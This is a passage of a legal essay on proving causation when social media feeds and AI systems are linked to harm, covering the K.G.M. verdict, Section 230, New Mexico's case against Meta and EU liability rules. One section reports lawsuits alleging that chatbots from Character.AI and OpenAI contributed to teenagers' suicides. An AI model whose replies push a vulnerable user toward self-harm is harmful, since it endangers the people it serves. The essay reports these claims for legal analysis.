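The exception fits overdetermination better than preemption. If one feed showed her the clip at eight and a rival would have shown it at nine, only the first feed was operating. A literal reading of the Council's directions would let the judge include the but-for sentence, and the first company could win even though its feed started her on the diet. Her lawyer would have to persuade the judge that the exception, which is meant to stop wrongdoers from escaping liability by blaming each other, should apply here too.

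### Blaming someone who acted later

California courts once instructed jurors to look for a "proximate cause". In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a 12-year-old boy who drowned, the jury had found the defendants negligent but decided that their negligence was not a proximate cause of his death. California's Supreme Court rejected the instruction, partly because jurors could take "proximate" to mean nearest in time or place. In a human-AI system, the nearest cause is usually a person, so a jury that made this mistake would rarely consider the software.

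Instruction 431, which appears in the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions* (2026), deals with harm that has several causes. A negligent defendant whose conduct was a substantial factor is responsible even if another person or event was one too. To escape on the ground that someone else acted later, a defendant needs the defence of *superseding cause*. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), it has to prove all of the following:

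1. The other person acted after the defendant did.
2. A reasonable person would consider that act a highly unusual response to the situation.
3. The defendant did not know, and had no reason to expect, that the other person would act wrongfully.
4. The harm was of a different kind from what one could have expected from the defendant's conduct.

Suppose a vendor carelessly sells an agency a faulty risk score, and a caseworker accepts a wrong flag and removes a child from a safe home. The vendor would struggle to prove the second point, because agencies buy scores for their staff to use, and the fourth, because wrongful removal is the harm one would expect from a wrong flag. The defence would be much stronger if the caseworker had used the flag to blackmail the family.

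A crime doesn't automatically break the chain of causation. In a 1970 ruling that the Council quotes, a California court warned that "extraordinary" could mean either unforeseeable or outside what an ordinary person would do. Only the first meaning is correct. Few people respond to any situation by committing a serious crime, so the second meaning would excuse almost every company that failed to guard against such a crime. The defendant had to foresee the general kind of harm, not the precise way it happened.

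The defence covers third parties, so a platform can't use it against the injured user herself. If she was careless, jurors can assign her part of the responsibility, which reduces her compensation.

### What the K.G.M. jury decided

K.G.M., the young woman who said she had been on social media all day as a child, sued four companies. TikTok and Snap settled, and the case continued against Meta over Instagram and Google over YouTube. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents her, describes the case as the first over social media addiction to reach an American jury.

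Claimants in such cases must prove both *general causation*, meaning that a product can cause this kind of harm, and *specific causation*, meaning that it harmed this person. *JCCP Sargon Ruling* (2025), from the group of California cases that included hers, addresses the companies' pretrial request to exclude all 11 of the claimants' experts on general causation. Her case still went to trial.

At trial, Meta focused on specific causation. It argued that K.G.M.'s problems were separate from her use of social media and pointed to her turbulent home life. According to Fortune (2026), it also said that none of her therapists had identified social media as "the cause". That evidence was relevant, but she had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. YouTube focused less on her medical history than on how she had used its service, which it argued was not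 social media.

PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that the plaintiff's lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The judge told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff had seen.

The jury found against both companies on 25 March 2026. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube required jurors to decide separately whether negligent design or operation was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm and whether the failure to warn was a substantial factor. They answered yes to both. A warning can prevent harm only if somebody acts on it, so the second answer implies that a warning would probably have changed what K.G.M. or the adults around her did.

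The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, or $2.1 million and $0.9 million of the compensation. These shares add up to 100%, so none of the responsibility went to her home life or to TikTok and Snap. The shares divide responsibility between the two companies and don't mean that 70% of her illness would have disappeared without Instagram. The jury was split, according to Yuan (2026). In California, nine of 12 jurors are enough for a civil verdict.

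Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that on 9 June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found the evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that Instagram's design features were a substantial factor. Her ruling means only that a reasonable jury could reach that conclusion, which is weaker than saying the conclusion was correct.

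*YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) reports that Meta appealed on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health problems can't be traced to one app. Under instruction 431, that argument fails if several apps contributed. Meta would have a stronger argument if it could show that K.G.M. would have been just as ill without its negligent design, because she would have spent the same hours on another app. The companies' other main argument is that the law protects them from such claims altogether.

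### Section 230 and the problem of content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a stranger posts the diet clip and the injured user sues the platform for failing to remove it, Section 230 protects the platform, but it doesn't protect a company from claims about things the company made itself. For example, in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a claim that Snapchat's speed filter and reward system had encouraged dangerous driving.

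The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026) reports Judge Kuhl's view that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, including the features in K.G.M.'s case.

Recommendations are harder to classify because they combine the company's software with other people's posts. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm promoted a video of a dangerous challenge to her. A federal appeals court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not protect it. Other courts treat recommending a post as part of publishing it.

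A claimant therefore has to choose how to describe what hurt her. K.G.M. could leave the content out because her case was about compulsive use. The user injured by the diet clip can't easily do this. If she complains that the feed kept her scrolling for hours, she may avoid Section 230, but that doesn't explain why she took up that particular diet. Her argument for causation is much stronger if she complains that the feed chose to show her the clip, but some courts would dismiss that claim.

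### When someone else commits the crime

The New York case *Patterson v. Meta* shows how serious the consequences of this choice can be. In May 2022, a gunman murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo. Survivors and victims' relatives sued Meta and other companies, arguing that their platforms had addicted him and fed him racist material. In July 2025, an appeals court dismissed the claims by three votes to two.

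The majority held that Section 230 protected the recommendations. It said the First Amendment would protect them if they were instead the platforms' own speech. The majority added that a claim based on addiction alone would fail on causation. In its view, addictive features could not reasonably be said to have caused a mass murder, whatever the content, and the gunman's unforeseeable crimes broke the causal chain.

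This reasoning is persuasive if we ignore the content, because many people use social media compulsively and almost none of them commit murder. It is weaker if we consider the content, because other killers had become radicalised online by 2022, which arguably made the general kind of harm foreseeable. The two dissenting judges would have let the claims about the platforms' design continue.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for hosting and recommending the group's posts. The anti-terrorism law they relied on requires a defendant to have knowingly provided substantial assistance. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that the companies had not done so. Their algorithms had matched the group's posts to users much as they matched any other content, and the relatives did not allege that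 the attacker had used the platforms to plan the attack.

*Taamneh* is weak support for a company that denies contributing to a harm. Aiding and abetting, the claim in that case, requires culpable participation in someone else's wrong, but a careless company can be a substantial factor in a harm without wanting to help anyone.

### Chatbots and suicide

Section 230 fits chatbot makers less well as a defence, because the company's own software composes the words. But when a user dies by suicide, American courts have traditionally, with exceptions, treated the suicide as breaking the chain of causation.

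A mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, saying that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

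Chat logs give courts unusually detailed evidence in these cases. A log contains every message in order, so a court can check whether a person mentioned suicide before the chatbot did and how the chatbot replied. To decide what the person would have done without those replies, the court would also need evidence about their earlier state of mind, the help they had from other people, and any change in their plans during the conversations.

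### "A cause" of a crisis in New Mexico

A state can bring a claim about a whole population. In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury first decided whether the company had misled people about the safety of its apps. To count the violations, jurors then had to estimate how many people under 18 had used an app because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if informed. They estimated 75,000, which came to $375 million at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each.

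Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court then heard the state's claim that Meta had created a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. He ruled for the state on 6 August 2026. He found that the effects of Meta's apps had spread to schools, hospitals and police, and that the apps were "a cause of" the state's youth mental health crisis and had contributed to it substantially.

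The judge relied on New Mexico's standard jury instruction, which says a cause must contribute to the harm and be a "significant link" to it, but doesn't have to be the only explanation or the nearest in time or place. He quoted the instruction's optional but-for clause but did not find that there would have been no crisis without Meta. That would have been hard to show, since he accepted that poverty, violence and other conditions in the state also harm young people.

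These conditions did not excuse Meta. The judge compared New Mexico's teenagers to the "eggshell plaintiff", an unusually fragile person whom a defendant must compensate for the full injury even if a healthier person would have suffered less. The rule stops a company from blaming its victims' vulnerability, but doesn't make it responsible for problems they would have had anyway.

It also didn't help Meta that other companies had contributed. A witness for the state named Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit and Discord, and testified that Snapchat was the main app that criminals used for sexual extortion. The judge followed a California ruling on lead paint, in which the court had written that "proportionality is not a causation issue". The other companies' contributions could reduce what Meta had to do, but they didn't affect whether it was liable.

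### Criminals who used the service

Part of the harm came from adults who contacted children to exploit them. The judge treated these crimes as a reason to examine who had introduced the adults to the children. According to an internal Meta document from 2019, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In a 2020 chat, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules.

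Both figures relate much more directly to the harm than the evidence in *Taamneh* did. They describe introductions between likely offenders and possible victims, and show that Meta knew about the problem. But neither figure estimates how many crimes the recommendations caused, because some of these adults would have found children by searching for them.

The judge also compared Meta's apps. WhatsApp carries private messages, and criminals can use it too, but it doesn't recommend strangers or posts. He found WhatsApp was not a contributing cause and exempted it from his orders. The comparison is informal, since different people may use the three apps in different ways, but it helps to separate the effect of recommendations from the effect of giving people a way to communicate.

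Meta argued that a shortage of police resources was an independent cause of the exploitation. The judge replied that Meta could not "outsource the consequences" of problems on its apps to the state. He compared Meta to the owner of a shop or bar, who can be liable for repeated crimes that result from how the business operates.

### How the judge reached $567 million

Meta had compared itself to a factory that pollutes the air. A court could order the factory to stop the pollution and repair the existing damage, but not close it or make it treat unrelated illnesses for years. The judge accepted the analogy and ordered Meta to reduce the harm only "to the extent of its contribution". He set the payment in four steps:

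1. He began with the state's estimate of what it would cost to carry out a 15-year plan by Dana Weiner, an expert in child welfare.
2. He cut the period to five years, because a longer plan would pay for harms that did not yet exist.
3. He excluded the construction of new hospitals and clinics.
4. He reduced the amount because other companies shared responsibility, using Meta's market share for most of the categories.

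The result was $420 million for treatment, $90 million for screening, $33 million for awareness and prevention, $15 million for referrals and $9 million for running and evaluating the programme.

The fourth step is the hardest to check because the judge did not state the market share he used. The full five-year cost of treatment would be $1.05 billion if the share was 40%, or $700 million if it was 60%.

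Market share is also a poor measure of contribution to harm. The judge had explained that it mattered whether teenagers' use was harmful, not only how often they used each app, and that schools had more trouble with Instagram than with apps teenagers used more. By that reasoning, Meta's share of the harm could be larger than its share of the market. But the judge had little else to base a division on, because Meta had not proposed a way to divide the liability.

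### Why he left the algorithms alone

The judge found that Meta's recommendations could trap users in harmful "rabbit holes". An expert witness, Arvind Narayanan, had testified that Meta could instead design its algorithms to give more weight to safety, education or what users say they value. Yet the judge refused to order any change to the algorithms' design. His other orders explain where he drew the line:

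| Feature | Order for users under 18 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending their accounts to adults they aren't connected to | Forbidden | These introductions did the most to enable exploitation |
| Push notifications | None at night or in school hours, with exceptions such as urgent alerts | Little connection to content |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them | Little connection to content |
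| Autoplay and endless scrolling | No change | Common across the industry and closely tied to how posts appear |
| Algorithms that choose posts | No change | Vague requests, and a likely conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment |

He also limited teenagers to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, an average of about three hours a day.

The judge had already held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability for its design. An order about which posts to show raised a separate problem because it would directly control how Meta presents other people's content. He was also reluctant to limit one company when its rivals were not in court. Teenagers might move to those rivals, and Meta would lose business without much benefit to anyone.

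The state's requests made the judge's decision easier because he considered them "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". A more precise request, such as a date-ordered feed by default, would have met that objection but still changed which posts people see first. The judge found that the algorithms contributed to the harm, so causation was not the obstacle, but he concluded that legislators or regulators would have to deal with them.

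### The European Union's new liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which sets rules on defective products, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product even if people use it only online. The harms people can claim compensation for include medically recognised damage to psychological health, which could cover an eating disorder.

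The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but courts must presume some of these in certain situations. If she proves that the product was defective and that her injury is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes the link. It can also presume the defect, the link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

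National courts will have to decide how likely causation must be. A user who could show only that engagement ranking raises the risk of injury by a quarter would probably fail. She would have a better chance with logs showing that the feed sent her dieting videos before she searched for any.

Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the company's liability to the victim is not reduced, although it may be able to recover money from the third party. For example, a platform with a defective feed could not reduce what it owes the victim on the grounds that a stranger made the diet clip. The victim's own fault, however, can reduce or eliminate her compensation.

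She would first have to persuade a court that the feed itself was defective. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of media files, from the definition of a product. A dangerous video is therefore not a defective product, but software that keeps sending such videos to vulnerable people might be. American courts have made much the same distinction between content and design, but European courts have not yet decided where one ends and the other begins.

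### Duties that don't depend on an identified victim

The EU's AI Act requires less certainty about causation because its rule on serious incidents triggers a report, not compensation. An incident is serious if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or certain other harms. Makers of high-risk systems will have to report such incidents to the authorities once they establish a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one.

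"Indirectly" covers harm that results from a person acting on a system's output, as it does in the OECD's definition of an incident. The European Commission's 2025 draft guidance gives the example of an AI system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to make a wrong diagnosis. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police tools that estimate someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, but not ordinary social media feeds. A new tool like VioGén would therefore fall under the rule if a wrong low rating led officers to leave a woman unprotected and her husband then killed her.

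For feeds, the more important law is the Digital Services Act. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these platforms must assess the systemic risks that arise from their design, their algorithms and the way people use them. These include risks to children, public health, and users' physical and mental well-being. The platforms must then take reasonable and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing their recommendation systems. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

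The Commission doesn't have to identify an injured user or show that a different feed would have kept her well. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law through addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. It objected that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users. The judge in New Mexico had declined to change some of the same features.

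This approach suits harm spread over many people, such as the 100 extra diet injuries that no one can match to particular users. The evidence can come from a trial, an internal study or a plausible mechanism, and the regulator can act before anyone is hurt. But a company can formally satisfy the duty with a long assessment and weak measures, so the result depends on how well the regulator can test the company's claims.

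The Digital Services Act also allows users to seek compensation for damage caused by a platform's breach. A user could rely on the Commission's findings about the platform, but she would still have to prove that the breach harmed her.
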